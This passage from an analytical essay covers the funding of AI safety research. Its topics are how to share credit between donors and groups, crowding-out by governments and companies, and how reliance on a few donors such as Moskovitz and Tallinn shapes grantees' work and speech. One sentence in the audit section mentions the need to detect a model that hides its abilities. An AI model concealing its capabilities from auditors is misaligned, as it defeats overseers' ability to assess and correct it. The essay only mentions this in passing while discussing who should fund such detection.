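Even if every employee earned the full market rate, the donor might not deserve all the credit for the research, because the money would have achieved little without people able to use it. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, credits each party with the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties could join. These shares always add up to 100 percent, unlike those under the counterfactual rule.

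If a project needs one donor and one group, nothing happens until both have joined, so whichever joins second adds the whole project. Each joins second in one of the two possible orders, so each gets half the credit.

Now suppose either of two groups, A and B, could do the project, and the donor will fund only one. There are six possible orders of the donor, A and B.

| Order of joining | Who completes the project |
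|---|---|
| Donor, A, B | A |
| Donor, B, A | B |
| A, donor, B | Donor |
| B, donor, A | Donor |
| A, B, donor | Donor |
| B, A, donor | Donor |

The donor completes the project in four of the six orders and gets two thirds of the credit, while each group gets one sixth. With two interchangeable donors and one group, the group gets two thirds and each donor gets one sixth.

When a project needs only one donor and one group, and any of m donors and n groups would do, the donors together get n/(m + n) of the credit. If nine groups compete for one donor's grant, the donor gets 90 percent.

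That result depends on the groups competing for a single grant. If the donor can afford to fund all nine, and each does a separate project, the donor and the group each get half the credit for that group's project. Adding groups then produces more research without reducing any group's share of the credit.

Donors are also rarely perfect substitutes for each other. Suppose a second donor could replace only a fraction f of the first donor's money, and the group's output is proportional to its funding. The shares are then:

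- (3 + f)/6 for the group
- (3 − 2f)/6 for the main donor
- f/6 for the second donor

In 2022, Tallinn supplied about 11 percent of Redwood's gifts. If he could have given no more than that, while Moskovitz and Tuna could have funded everything, Redwood would get 52 percent of the credit, the couple 46 percent and Tallinn 2 percent. If he could have replaced all of the couple's money, Redwood's share would rise to two thirds.

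The Shapley value is less useful for working out who bears the cost. In the example with two groups, the group that never gets the grant still receives a sixth of the credit only because it was available, and a backup donor who never gives money can also receive credit. The shares measure how hard each party is to replace, so they depend on whether money or capable people are scarcer.

### Are people scarcer than money?

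Berger told Smith that Redwood's infrastructure would not exist without philanthropy, so money is essential. The researchers also seem hard to replace. Berger said that governments in the United States, Britain and elsewhere have set up AI safety institutes but have had trouble keeping staff. This has happened even though the institutes have public money, though civil service pay rules may explain part of the problem.

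Coefficient says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and its recent grants fit that description. It approved an initial $10 million for the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that would encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The approval came 12 days after their first conversation, and a funder short of money would have less reason to move so quickly.

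But Coefficient also expects to keep turning down many proposals, including good ones. It says its main constraint is its own staff time, so grantmakers are in short supply too. A group can be short of money even when its most likely funder has plenty, either because nobody has time to assess its proposal or because the funder prefers other work.

Each side also has a reason to stress the shortage it describes. Coefficient made its statement in a post that urged readers to apply for jobs and start organizations. Groups that say they lack money are often asking for donations.

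A skilled researcher's choice of job gives a rough way to compare the two. Suppose she could take a job at Anthropic and donate $300,000 of stock each year, or work at a nonprofit for $300,000 a year less. With the company's one-for-one match for newer staff, charities would get $600,000 a year from her donations. If all of that went to AI safety, she would do more for the field at the nonprofit only if her work there were worth over $600,000 a year more than the work of the person it would otherwise hire. This leaves aside any good or harm she might do at Anthropic. If capable people are as scarce as Coefficient suggests, some researchers could meet that standard.

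On balance, people seem scarcer than money for the kinds of work Coefficient favours. This strengthens the groups' claim to credit, but only partly, because so much of the money comes from one household. An irreplaceable group gets only about half the credit if no other donor could fund it. Its share would approach two thirds if a second donor of similar size were ready to step in.

### Founders and small donors

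Founders have a strong claim to credit when nobody else would have started the same organization. Coefficient thinks many people, especially at frontier AI companies, could do more good by starting their own projects. In September 2026, it launched Project Tailwind to find and fund these people, which suggests that potential founders are hard to find.

Founders can also contribute before any donor pays. Someone who leaves a job paying $1 million a year and spends six months planning a new group without a salary gives up $500,000 before tax, which no grant database will record. If donors then decline to fund the group, the founder bears the whole cost of the attempt. Some of the people who left jobs before FTX collapsed took this kind of risk.

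Many individuals also make small donations to AI safety, although the standard theory predicts that they won't. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong and the events venue Lighthaven, asked the public for $2 million. *Our 2026 Fundraiser* shows $1,457,155 raised, though this may include some large gifts. The total is less than 0.2 percent of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety this year, but it covers almost three quarters of Lightcone's goal.

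A matching pledge can make a small gift matter more. Suppose someone gives METR $100 and Tallinn matches it with $100 he would otherwise keep, so METR gets $200. We can divide the credit by averaging what each donor adds by joining first and by joining second. The small donor adds $100 or $200, for an average of $150. Tallinn adds nothing or $100, for an average of $50, although both gave the same amount.

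If Tallinn would have given the unclaimed $100 to another group that could use it equally well, the small donor gets no extra credit, and each donor is credited with $100. The small donor has moved Tallinn's money to METR but has not increased Tallinn's total giving to AI safety groups.

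## Whether philanthropy replaces spending by states and companies

A grant to an AI safety group adds less than its full amount to the field if a government or company reacts by spending less. The crowding-out rate is how much others cut their spending for each extra dollar given. At a rate of 0.6, a $10 million gift leads others to cut $6 million, so total spending rises by $4 million. At a rate of 1, total spending doesn't change. The rate is negative if a gift leads others to spend more, which economists call crowding in.

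Heutel (2009), in *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants*, reaches a result like Warr's for a benevolent government. If a citizen donates an extra dollar to a public good, the government can cut that person's taxes by a dollar and spend a dollar less on the good, so donations replace government spending dollar for dollar.

A government can't cut more than it spends. If it spends $2 million on outside AI safety research and donors add $10 million, it can cut at most 20 cents for each dollar donated. Where public spending is close to zero, the main risk is that donations delay spending that would otherwise have started.

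Donations could also lead states or companies to spend sooner. Suppose donors spend $30 million on testing AI models while a government considers a testing programme costing $30 million a year. If the donations pay to train staff and show that the tests work, the programme might start a year early, and the government would spend $30 million more. The crowding-out rate, meaning the fall in government spending per dollar donated, would then be −1. If ministers instead decide that the donors are already dealing with the problem and delay the programme by a year, the government would spend $30 million less, and the rate would be 1.

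### How donors respond to government money

Most studies of crowding out look at how private donors react when a government funds a charity. Simply comparing donations with government grants is misleading because, for example, a hurricane makes both donors and governments give more to the Red Cross, so one seems to have caused the other. In 1998, the economist Abigail Payne addressed this problem by using a state's overall transfers to individuals to predict government grants to its charities. Her estimate of crowding out rose from about zero to around 50 percent.

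Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, studied the tax returns of 8,062 American charities, mostly in social services, from 1985 to 2002. A $1,000 government grant reduced private gifts by $727. The drop seemed to come from reduced fundraising rather than from donors reacting to the grant itself. Charities that received a grant spent $137 less on fundraising, which cost them $772 in gifts. If they had kept up their fundraising, gifts would have risen by $45. Counting the money saved on fundraising, a charity gained $410 from the grant.

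Later studies by the same economists found different totals. Andreoni (2019), in *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, reports a crowding-out rate close to 100 percent among more than 13,000 Canadian charities. Income from fundraising events such as gala dinners fell, while direct donations from individuals rose. In Britain, he and two colleagues used over 5,000 applications for National Lottery grants, including cases where one charity won and another with a similar score did not. Winning raised a charity's total income long after the year of the award, and the data pointed to crowding in, especially for charities with incomes below £1 million.

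Heutel also found crowding in, of about 15 to 30 cents per dollar, in data on almost 30,000 American charities. His estimate holds fundraising constant, so it does not directly conflict with Andreoni and Payne. The comparable figure in their study is the $45 rise per $1,000, and both studies suggest that grants do not themselves put donors off. Heutel attributes the effect to grants signaling quality. It was strongest for young charities, which donors know less about, and in most versions of the analysis it reversed when charities were about 40 years old. Nearly all AI safety groups are younger than that. However, his statistical tests suggest that the variables he used to predict grants were weak, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

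Reviews of the literature find little crowding out on average. *The Philanthropic Consequence of Government Grants to Nonprofit Organizations* combines 60 studies and finds a correlation of only .01 to .06 between grants and donations. *Government support and charitable donations* (2017) finds that an extra dollar of government support reduced donations by an average of 64 cents in experiments, while donations rose by 6 cents in other data. One likely reason for the difference is that participants in an experiment can see the government's contribution, while ordinary donors often don't know that a charity has won a grant.

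### How governments respond to private money

These studies provide little evidence about whether Moskovitz's or Tallinn's giving reduces public spending. Heutel is unusual in testing both whether government grants affect private gifts and whether private gifts affect government grants. In his main estimates, an extra dollar of private gifts reduces government grants by between 30 cents and $1.90, but none of these estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero. When he left out the charities with the largest gifts and grants, the estimated effect was positive.

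State universities provide clearer evidence. *Government Free Riding in the Public Provision of Higher Education* finds, using data on more than 1,000 American public colleges, that each dollar of private gifts displaced 83 cents of state funding. The figure was 71 cents for research universities and about 87 cents for colleges that mainly award lower degrees. The paper compares these results with 45 cents in the 1960s and $1.07 in the 1980s. State legislatures can cut funding in response to gifts because they already fund these colleges every year.

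Global health is a closer comparison, because large foundations work there alongside governments. Lu, Schneider and colleagues (2010), in *Public financing of health in developing countries*, found that for every dollar of health aid governments received, they moved 43 cents to $1.14 of their own money to other uses. But where nongovernmental organizations received most of the aid, government health spending appeared to rise.

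Other researchers disputed the displacement result. *More Data and Appropriate Statistical Methods Needed* (Murray, Dieleman and colleagues, 2013) defended a rate of 46 cents on the dollar, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 24 to 67 cents. Two of the researchers behind it had worked on the original study. One of the papers challenging that study was later retracted because of mistakes in its statistical model. Murray and colleagues also pointed out that nobody knew whether governments restore their spending when aid falls. If they don't, a donor who leaves a field could do lasting damage.

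*Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing* (Federspiel and Borghi, 2026) finds a smaller effect in 105 low- and middle-income countries from 2005 to 2019, counting the Gates Foundation's grants as aid. More health aid through a government was associated with a modest fall in that government's own health spending. Several earlier studies the paper reviews found displacement only when the aid went through the government. A finance ministry can plan around money that passes through its own budget much more easily than around a grant to a charity.

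Donors can also make public spending a condition of their support. In *Development partner influence on domestic health financing contributions in Senegal*, one donor describes requiring the government to contribute at least 25 percent of what the donor provides. But several interviewees claimed that donor money led the government to spend less of its own on health, which some officials denied.

AI safety donors mostly fund nonprofits, so the health evidence suggests a low crowding-out rate for their grants too. The comparison is loose because the health ministries in these studies had established budgets. Free tools may be the closest these donors come to supporting governments directly. Coefficient Giving helped pay for Cybench and LAB-Bench, which test AI models' hacking and biology skills, and national AI safety institutes have adopted such tests. An institute that gets a test for free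 can either spend the savings on running more tests or ask for a smaller budget.

### What states and companies pay for outside research

Companies fund safety work on their own models, but that money does not pay for researchers who are free to criticize the companies. The table, from Manifund's November bulletin, shows public and company support for work outside the companies.

| Programme | Who pays | Size |
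|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | UK AI Security Institute, with companies and philanthropies | Over £27m |
| AI Forge | US defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation | About $1.5m per award, for one year |
| Compute for British research on AI agents | Nvidia | Valued at $250m over five years |
| Call for research on multi-agent safety | Google DeepMind, Google.org, the British research agency ARIA and philanthropies | Up to $10m |
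| Mercor AI Safety Fund | Mercor, a company with a platform of experts for hire | $5m |
| AI Safety Fund | AI companies in the Frontier Model Forum, with philanthropies | Over $10m since 2023 |

The last of these funds appears to be winding down. It gave out most of its money in 2024 and 2025 and has announced no grantees in 2026. Nvidia's pledge is by far the largest in the table, but it consists of computing power, which can't pay a researcher's salary and probably costs Nvidia less to supply than the stated value.

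The Alignment Project, one year of Nvidia's pledge, the full multi-agent call and Mercor's fund add up to about $100 million, or 5 percent of the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects its listed funders to give in 2026. The Alignment Project accounts for about $35 million of that, at $1.30 to the pound. The total overstates the public and corporate share because philanthropies contribute to two of the programmes. But it also leaves out AI Forge, for which Manifund gives no total. Even ten AI Forge awards would add only $15 million.

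The biggest omission from the total is what government institutes spend on their own staff and testing. In 2023 the British government announced an initial £100 million for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. If the institute spent that much in one year, the total would rise to about $230 million, equal to 12 percent of expected philanthropic giving in 2026 or 41 percent of giving in 2025. Government spending may therefore have been much closer to philanthropic giving a year or two ago than it appears from the current figures. Counting institutes in other countries would narrow the gap further.

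### Free-riding or filling a gap

AI companies benefit when outsiders find faults in their models, and donors often pay for that work, as with Redwood's investigation of OpenAI's agents. A donation replaces company spending only if the company would otherwise have paid. If OpenAI would not have funded an outside review itself, the donation paid for a review that would not otherwise have happened, though the company may still be free-riding on donors.

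Some groups also refuse company money because they want to be able to criticize the industry. METR is one, and the Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies, their employees or governments. Companies can hardly be blamed for not funding these groups, but they could still support outside work through a pool they don't control, as several have done with the Alignment Project.

Berger sees philanthropy as filling a gap. He told Smith that governments will not move as fast as donors and that "you don't necessarily want" companies regulating themselves. In his view, philanthropy can pay for expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and regulators may later hire the people it has trained. Rob Reich, speaking to Asterisk about philanthropy in general, similarly said that donors should pay for long experiments and then ask the public, usually through a legislature, to expand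 the ones that succeed.

There are signs that public institutions are building on AI safety work that philanthropists funded. According to Coefficient Giving, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute now work on AI control, which Redwood pioneered with Coefficient's support. Former students of BlueDot's courses work at the institute and at the United Nations. MATS, a research training programme that Coefficient has also funded, reports that 80 percent of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security, some of them in the US government. Coefficient chose these examples to persuade other donors, and none of them shows that a government increased its budget because of philanthropy. Without philanthropic funding, the institute might have hired other people and developed its own methods.

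Donors could even make it harder for governments to build expertise. Berger says public institutes have struggled to keep staff. If nonprofits use grants to pay more than the civil service can, some people trained for government may leave or never join.

If states and companies were mainly free-riding, their spending should stay flat or fall as donors give more, whereas it should rise after a delay if donors were laying the groundwork for public programmes. In 2026, philanthropic spending and spending by states and companies have both grown. Manifund expects philanthropic giving to more than triple, Mercor announced its fund in September and Nvidia made its pledge in October. But both increases could have the same cause, since more capable models and that summer's incidents could have alarmed everyone at once.

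The argument that philanthropy fills a gap seems more convincing for governments than for companies. Governments were spending little on outside safety research when donors started, so donations had little to replace, and there is some evidence that the people and methods they supported reached public institutes. Companies now have the money and technical knowledge to support outside research, but the Frontier Model Forum's fund has only about $10 million, compared with Anthropic's quarterly revenue of almost $17 billion.

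Berger told Asterisk that governments and markets leave many public goods underfunded, which gives philanthropy a much broader role than running experiments. If he is right, some of the funding gap may never close, because most of the people a country protects by reducing AI risk live elsewhere and can't vote in its elections.

### What laws requiring paid audits would change

Laws such as Illinois SB 315, which require AI developers to pay for outside audits, would move some of the cost of scrutinizing AI models from donors to companies. Shareholders would bear that cost, or customers would if companies raised prices. The laws would also reduce free-riding, because a company could no longer wait for a donor to pay for scrutiny of its models.

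When a state or company takes over a cost that donors were covering, the effect on total spending depends on what the donors do with the money they save. Suppose donors pay $5 million a year for reviews of one company's models, and a law makes the company pay instead. Total spending rises by $5 million if the donors spend their money on other safety work, and doesn't change if they keep it. Andreoni and Payne found that lower donations offset 73 percent of government grants. At that rate, the total would rise by about $1.4 million, though AI safety donors may behave very differently.

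An audit fee also covers only part of what donors now fund. Auditors need ways to detect a model that hides its abilities, but a firm that paid to develop them would bear the whole cost while its competitors used the results. Donors or governments would probably still have to fund basic research, public data on AI progress and the training of new auditors. The same research grant could achieve more, though, if audits created a paying market for the results.

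Groups that refuse company money would face an awkward choice between accepting fees for audits, leaving the audits to commercial firms, and asking for a system in which a public body collects the fees and assigns the auditors.

### Donors who wait for other donors

Donors can also free-ride on each other. Suppose a group needs $1 million and everyone expects Coefficient to cover any shortfall. If a smaller donor gives $100,000, Coefficient gives $900,000 and spends the other $100,000 on its next-best option. The group's budget doesn't change, and the smaller donor has in effect paid for something Coefficient chose. A donor who doesn't want that may prefer to keep the money.

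The problem is smaller if donors support work that the largest funder won't. Coefficient Giving said in 2025 that it could typically recommend to outside donors grants that were two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. Some conservative policy groups, for example, may not be a good fit for Good Ventures. If a grant to such a group were three times as cost-effective, $100,000 would do as much good as $300,000 of Good Ventures' marginal spending. Coefficient wants to attract these donors, which is a reason for some caution about its estimate, but it has also admitted to gaps in its own giving. It was slow to expand its technical safety grants and says it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already making such grants.

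A large donor's grant can also discourage a group from seeking other donors, as government grants did with the charities Andreoni and Payne studied. A group that has just received three years of funding has little reason to spend its director's time on small donors. Small donors may then appear to be free-riding when nobody has asked them to give.

Waiting is a particular problem for projects that need a minimum amount to start. If no single donor can pay for a new laboratory, each may hold back because a gift would be wasted unless others gave too. Andreoni describes fundraisers solving this by raising about 30 percent of their goal from a few large donors before announcing a campaign. The early gifts reassure other donors that the project will go ahead, and a large enough gift suggests that someone well informed thinks the project is good.

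Matching offers give other donors a more direct reason to give. Texas ran a programme that matched private gifts to eight public university campuses. Inside Higher Ed reports that private gifts to those campuses rose by 37.2 percent a year, or about $6.7 million, compared with universities outside the programme. Some of that money might otherwise have gone to other causes. In AI safety, Coefficient Giving has occasionally offered one-to-one matches, and a grantee's limit on the share of its funding that comes from Good Ventures can have the same effect.

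A matching offer encourages new gifts only while those gifts would unlock more money. When Tallinn made his conditional offer to Lightcone Commons, the launch announcement's tentative list of funders already showed about $14 million from others, according to Manifund. The offer may have helped persuade those funders before the launch, but later gifts would not have unlocked any more of Tallinn's money.

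The Survival and Flourishing Fund plans to award a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between frontier AI companies, which would look for security problems before the companies release their models. Tallinn will give at least $5 million. He has offered up to $5 million more to match other funders, apparently at $1 for every $2 they give, since $10 million from them would bring the prize to its $20 million maximum. The companies could pay for these inspections themselves, so the prize adds to safety spending only if they would not have done so without it.

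## How reliance on a few donors can shape research and speech

A group that gets 90 percent of its money from one donor has reason to think about what that donor wants, even if the donor never asks for anything. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik developed a general account of this, called resource dependence theory, in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). In their theory, outsiders who supply the money, staff and other resources an organization needs to survive gain power over what it does.

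A supplier's power over an organization depends on how badly the organization needs the resource, how freely the supplier can decide who gets it, and how few other suppliers there are. By these measures, the largest AI safety donors are powerful. Gifts made up about 98 percent of Redwood Research's revenue over four years. Moskovitz and Tuna don't have to renew a grant when it ends, and very few other donors could replace one worth tens of millions of dollars. But if capable groups are scarcer than money, as Coefficient Giving suggests, donors who want results also depend on the groups.

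Suppose a group spends $10 million a year and wants to publish criticism that has a 5 percent chance of driving away its main donor. If that donor supplies 20 percent of the budget, the expected loss is $100,000 a year, and the group would survive losing the donor. If the donor supplies 90 percent, the expected loss is $450,000 a year, and losing the donor would probably close the group. The director might then decide not to publish, although the donor has made no threat and might not have minded the criticism.

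Donors can shape a field by helping to start groups, setting conditions, and deciding to stop funding. Applicants' guesses about what donors want can also shape it.

### Which groups donors help to start

Coefficient Giving usually finds grants through its own research rather than through applications, according to Manifund. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient Giving says it switched to this approval process to speed up decisions and leave more of them to the people who know most about each grant. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient Giving's AI-focused grant teams, so the $1 billion Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026 is about $23 million per person.

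Coefficient names two grantmakers who recommended Redwood's latest grant and two who recommended Epoch's, though grants of that size may need more approvals than a typical one. Having few approvers can help an unusual project, because the applicants have to convince two people instead of a committee. It also means one grantmaker's doubts can end a project's best chance of funding.

Project Tailwind, Coefficient's programme for new organizations, offers $200,000 to more than $200 million and automatically filters out submissions unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. It includes a list of initiatives Coefficient wants to fund. A founder whose idea is on the list probably has a much easier start than one who thinks the list is mistaken.

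The Survival and Flourishing Fund spreads its early decisions more widely. Around 40 people each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for quick grants, so a new project may need to convince only one of them. But their budgets total about $20 million, or 2 percent of what Coefficient expects to commit.

One dispute is over whether donors' preferences have discouraged people from starting conservative AI policy groups. Good Ventures told Open Philanthropy it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, argued in late 2024 that this gave people a strong reason not to start such groups, because the other donors Open Philanthropy advised turned down most of its suggestions. Open Philanthropy's AI governance team replied that it had consistently helped such work find money. The team said it had found only a few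 promising opportunities after years of searching, although millions of dollars, and perhaps tens of millions, were available. It also said Good Ventures funded a lot of work that engages with Republicans.

Both accounts could be right. If conservatives who worry about AI believe the main donor won't support them, few will start groups, and a funder that looks for such groups will find few. The donor's preferences may therefore have contributed to the shortage.

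### What applicants propose in anticipation

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives applicants a statement of Jaan Tallinn's philanthropic priorities. They include speed limits on training AI models, liability laws and a global off switch, as well as constructive work such as AI tools for health. Liron Shapira, an evaluator in the 2026 round, told potential applicants that funding "all comes down to Jaan's philanthropic priorities" (Shapira, 2026, *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*). Publishing the list saves people from writing hopeless applications. It also gives a researcher choosing between two projects a reason to pick the one closer to Tallinn's list.

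But applicants often can't tell what will succeed. SFF's 2026 guidance named Tallinn as the funder, yet Moskovitz supplied 46 percent of the money in the main round. The fund had expected to give $2 million to $4 million through its Freedom Track, which supports uses of AI that protect individual liberty. It recommended $31.22 million, more than for any other track. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a critique by one of the 2026 evaluators, says that almost no applicants can predict how much they will get.

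Open Philanthropy's AI governance team has said that most guesses it heard about why it had declined a grant were wrong. That is reassuring about its motives, but wrong guesses can still change research. A group might wrongly assume that a donor dislikes a subject and drop a project the donor would have welcomed. The donor never sees the proposal, so nobody corrects the mistake.

Applicants may also be careful about what they say. Open Philanthropy's team wrote in a 2024 post that it was normal for grantees to disagree with it. It had funded hundreds of people who rejected a basic premise of its work on global catastrophic risks, including some who doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe at all. In a comment on the post, Habryka accepted that Open Philanthropy was happy to work with its critics, but he was less sure about the donor whose grants it recommended. His best guess was that publicly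 criticizing Good Ventures or Moskovitz could affect whether a group got their money, and that criticizing Open Philanthropy mattered much less.

### Conditions on grants

Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds, did not process some of the grants that evaluators recommended in the 2026 round. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged in September that the process had caused "confusion and uncertainty", delays and a backlash from some evaluators. The company says it does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, according to Manifund. The company also does not want to recommend work that would predictably make public debate about AI angrier and coarser.

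A rule against inflaming debate is harder to apply than a rule against advocating violence, because it leaves much more to the funder's judgment. A campaigner who says that AI companies could kill everyone may be giving a sincere forecast, but many people would find it inflammatory. The fund recommended money in 2025 for MIRI, whose leaders make that forecast, so alarming claims did not rule out a group then. Applicants can't be sure this still holds under the new terms.

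The company also asked nine outside organizations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose likely effects were in dispute. Four have been named publicly: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. The company says the panel has no power over decisions and that its own earlier messages were wrong to say the panel could approve or veto grants. But even a non-binding opinion could matter to an applicant, and it might come from a competitor for the fund's money, since FAR.AI won a recommendation in the same round.

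The evaluator's critique says the fund also tried out confusing eligibility rules, some meant to keep advocacy from taking a large share of its grants. It says these rules wasted evaluators' time and left several groups of people uncertain. Another evaluator from the round agreed with the critique, but said the fund had suggested waiting until it had a final policy in September before writing about their greatest concern, and chose to wait. However, a public attack on a funder by one of its own evaluators is unusual, and the fund's organizers answered it point by point.

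Donors can also set conditions on results. Reich warns that donors who demand measurable success within a year, and refuse a second grant without it, discourage the risky long-term work that philanthropy is best placed to support. Berger told Asterisk that much of Coefficient's work is "hits-based giving", in which perhaps 1 percent of grants produce nearly all the value, although it also gives heavily to charities with measurable results. Groups funded as possible hits should feel less pressure to show quick results, but renewal then depends more on a grantmaker's judgment and less on meeting a target, so it is harder for them to predict.

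### When a donor stops funding

Around 2024, Good Ventures stopped funding several areas that Open Philanthropy had supported, including wild animal welfare and the possible welfare of digital minds. *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (Timothy Telleen-Lawton, 2025) summarizes a podcast in which Habryka gave his account of the change. He believes Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation in mid-2023 or early 2024. After that, by Habryka's account, a project had to be "obviously low reputational risk", because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

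Telleen-Lawton warns that the episode is one-sided. Open Philanthropy turned down an invitation to record its own episode and sent a written response. Habryka also has a stake in the dispute, because Lightcone lost Good Ventures' support.

Habryka had set out the argument in more detail in his 2024 exchange with Open Philanthropy. He wrote that Good Ventures had once accepted almost every grant Open Philanthropy recommended, so a group could treat the two as one funder, but that Open Philanthropy was now more of a middleman. If Good Ventures didn't want to fund something, the group had to hope that one of several other donors would. Habryka thought most such grants never happened, though he said he was unsure and would not be surprised if 60 percent did.

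The head of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team was more hopeful in the post that Habryka was commenting on. Open Philanthropy had helped move tens of millions of dollars from other donors to groups working on catastrophic risks in the previous year, including some groups that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding. The post described Good Ventures as one of the most open and flexible of the AI funders that Open Philanthropy advised, and expressed hope that several funders of the same size would emerge, since some groups are a better fit for other donors.

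Habryka and the governance team disagreed most directly about how much of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced came from Good Ventures. Habryka put the share at 95 percent or more, and the team said this was untrue, including for its own work. Habryka replied that Good Ventures gave about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's advice. He credited Open Philanthropy with about $10 million a year of outside money from one large pooled project, less than 2 percent of the Good Ventures amount. But he agreed that Good Ventures' share could be much lower in AI governance, where he had less information.

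By 2025, other donors supplied about a fifth of the money Coefficient directed. This supports its claim to have diversified, but the figure covers all causes, and Habryka counted only gifts that would not have happened without Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz is also helping to fund Lightcone Commons, Habryka's new grant platform, and offered $10 million over its first year if it went well. This is some evidence that criticism does not bring a lasting penalty.

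Funding was tied more directly to speech in October 2026, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth, an alignment researcher. The fund said he had made public statements that were "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF", and that its donors would not pay the rest of the grant. He had already received a quick grant from the fund.

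When a donor stops funding a whole area, groups that did nothing wrong can lose their money, but other grantees have no reason to become more cautious about what they say. Wentworth's case affected one person, but everyone funded by the same donors could see that they might lose a grant over a public statement. Donors are entitled to refuse to support someone whose statements they find offensive. The effect on what other grantees say depends on how clearly they can tell what the donor found unacceptable.

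### The charge that funders favour Anthropic

Holly Elmore, executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in developing more powerful AI, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests", Transformer reports. The accusation rests partly on the career and family of Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and once shared a home with her brother Dario, its chief executive.

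Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025, according to *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025). He works on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models, and led development of the version it published in February 2026. By the time he joined, Berger had been running Open Philanthropy for more than a year.

Karnofsky also had close ties to OpenAI. He sat on its board from 2017 to 2021 under an arrangement that included a $30 million grant recommended by Open Philanthropy, and his wife once worked there and owned shares in it. When a critic asked in 2023 how he would handle these conflicts, he said he often opened meetings by disclosing his marriage. His wife had pledged 80 percent of her Anthropic shares to charity, but the pledge was not legally binding and did not cover her OpenAI shares. He added that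 the conflict might limit him to an advisory role in work on AI safety standards or keep him out of it altogether.

Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. The same critic pointed out that in 2017, when Karnofsky led Open Philanthropy, it largely stopped publishing its staff's relationships with grantees. Readers of its later grant pages therefore had less information for judging those grants than his personal openness might suggest.

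The donors also have financial ties to AI, since Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested early in Anthropic. Chen (2026) suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that both men's wealth depends heavily on AI, but gives no figures. Moskovitz's household has moved its Anthropic stake into a nonprofit, while Shapira describes Tallinn as one of the company's largest shareholders.

Berger told Smith that Coefficient was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". In 2024, its AI governance team wrote that frontier AI companies were creating enormous risks and that their safety and security precautions were inadequate. The team said its grantees regularly proposed policies that nearly all of these companies seemed to oppose. When some readers doubted this, the team posted examples of staff and grantees criticizing AI companies. The list mistakenly included two writers who worked for a publication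 that Coefficient had never funded, and the team corrected it.

Tallinn's grants are harder to reconcile with the charge. His priorities prominently include speed limits on training and a global off switch, which could cost Anthropic a great deal of money. He has also offered large grants to MIRI, which wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. Coefficient is the main funder of Transformer, which published Elmore's accusation and disclosed that funding in the same article.

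None of this rules out a subtler bias. A donor with friends or shares at Anthropic could fund people who want the company to be more careful while avoiding those who want it to stop. Transformer expects money from Anthropic's staff to follow roughly that pattern, with grants for testing, alignment research and practical policy but little for PauseAI or MIRI. It also quotes Karnofsky's argument for helping companies reduce risks in ways "that don't slow them down". Critics see this as motivated reasoning, but someone with no stake in Anthropic could believe the same thing.

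A funder could also turn down PauseAI US because it thinks protests don't work, fears for its reputation or prefers other groups. Researchers could separate these motives from loyalty to Anthropic by comparing similar applications from groups that criticize Anthropic and groups that criticize only its competitors. They would need records of rejected applications, which funders rarely publish. The conflicts of interest are serious, but the public evidence doesn't show that they determined any particular grant decision.

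### Independence from a company and from a donor

An investigator can be independent of the company it investigates and still depend on a donor. When Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and two METR researchers investigated OpenAI's agents in 2026, Redwood relied on its November 2025 grant from Coefficient. OpenAI could not have cut Redwood's budget in response to a harsh report. TNW calls the inquiry the closest thing to an independent audit of a frontier AI company's worst incident.

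But investigators need access as well as money. OpenAI let the three researchers work at its offices and could decline to invite them again. In Pfeffer and Salancik's terms, OpenAI also supplied something they needed.

Coefficient's main donors were early investors in Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI. A sceptic might therefore suspect Redwood, which Coefficient funds, of being too harsh if it investigated OpenAI and too lenient if it investigated Anthropic. METR refuses money from AI companies, but Tallinn, another early Anthropic investor, has offered it funding. The table shows how the direction of a possible bias depends on both the funder and the company under investigation.

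| Who pays the investigators | Inquiry into OpenAI | Inquiry into Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The company under investigation | May soften criticism to get more work | May soften criticism to get more work |
| A donor who owns Anthropic shares | Donor could gain if OpenAI looks bad | Donor could lose if Anthropic looks bad |
| A donor with no shares in either | No direct financial stake | No direct financial stake |

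A donor with no shares may still have strong opinions about AI. These incentives also don't prove that any investigator gave in to them. Karnofsky has noted that many Anthropic employees are part of the AI safety community's social life and could be a major source of donations for the nonprofits best placed to review the company. Leif Wenar told Transformer that industries will struggle to resist competitive pressure unless something holds all their companies to account.

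### When people suspect a hidden funder

A donor can damage a group's credibility without giving it any money. In 2025, during its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it. It wanted to know, among other things, who funded them and whether Musk was involved. The recipients included Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies.

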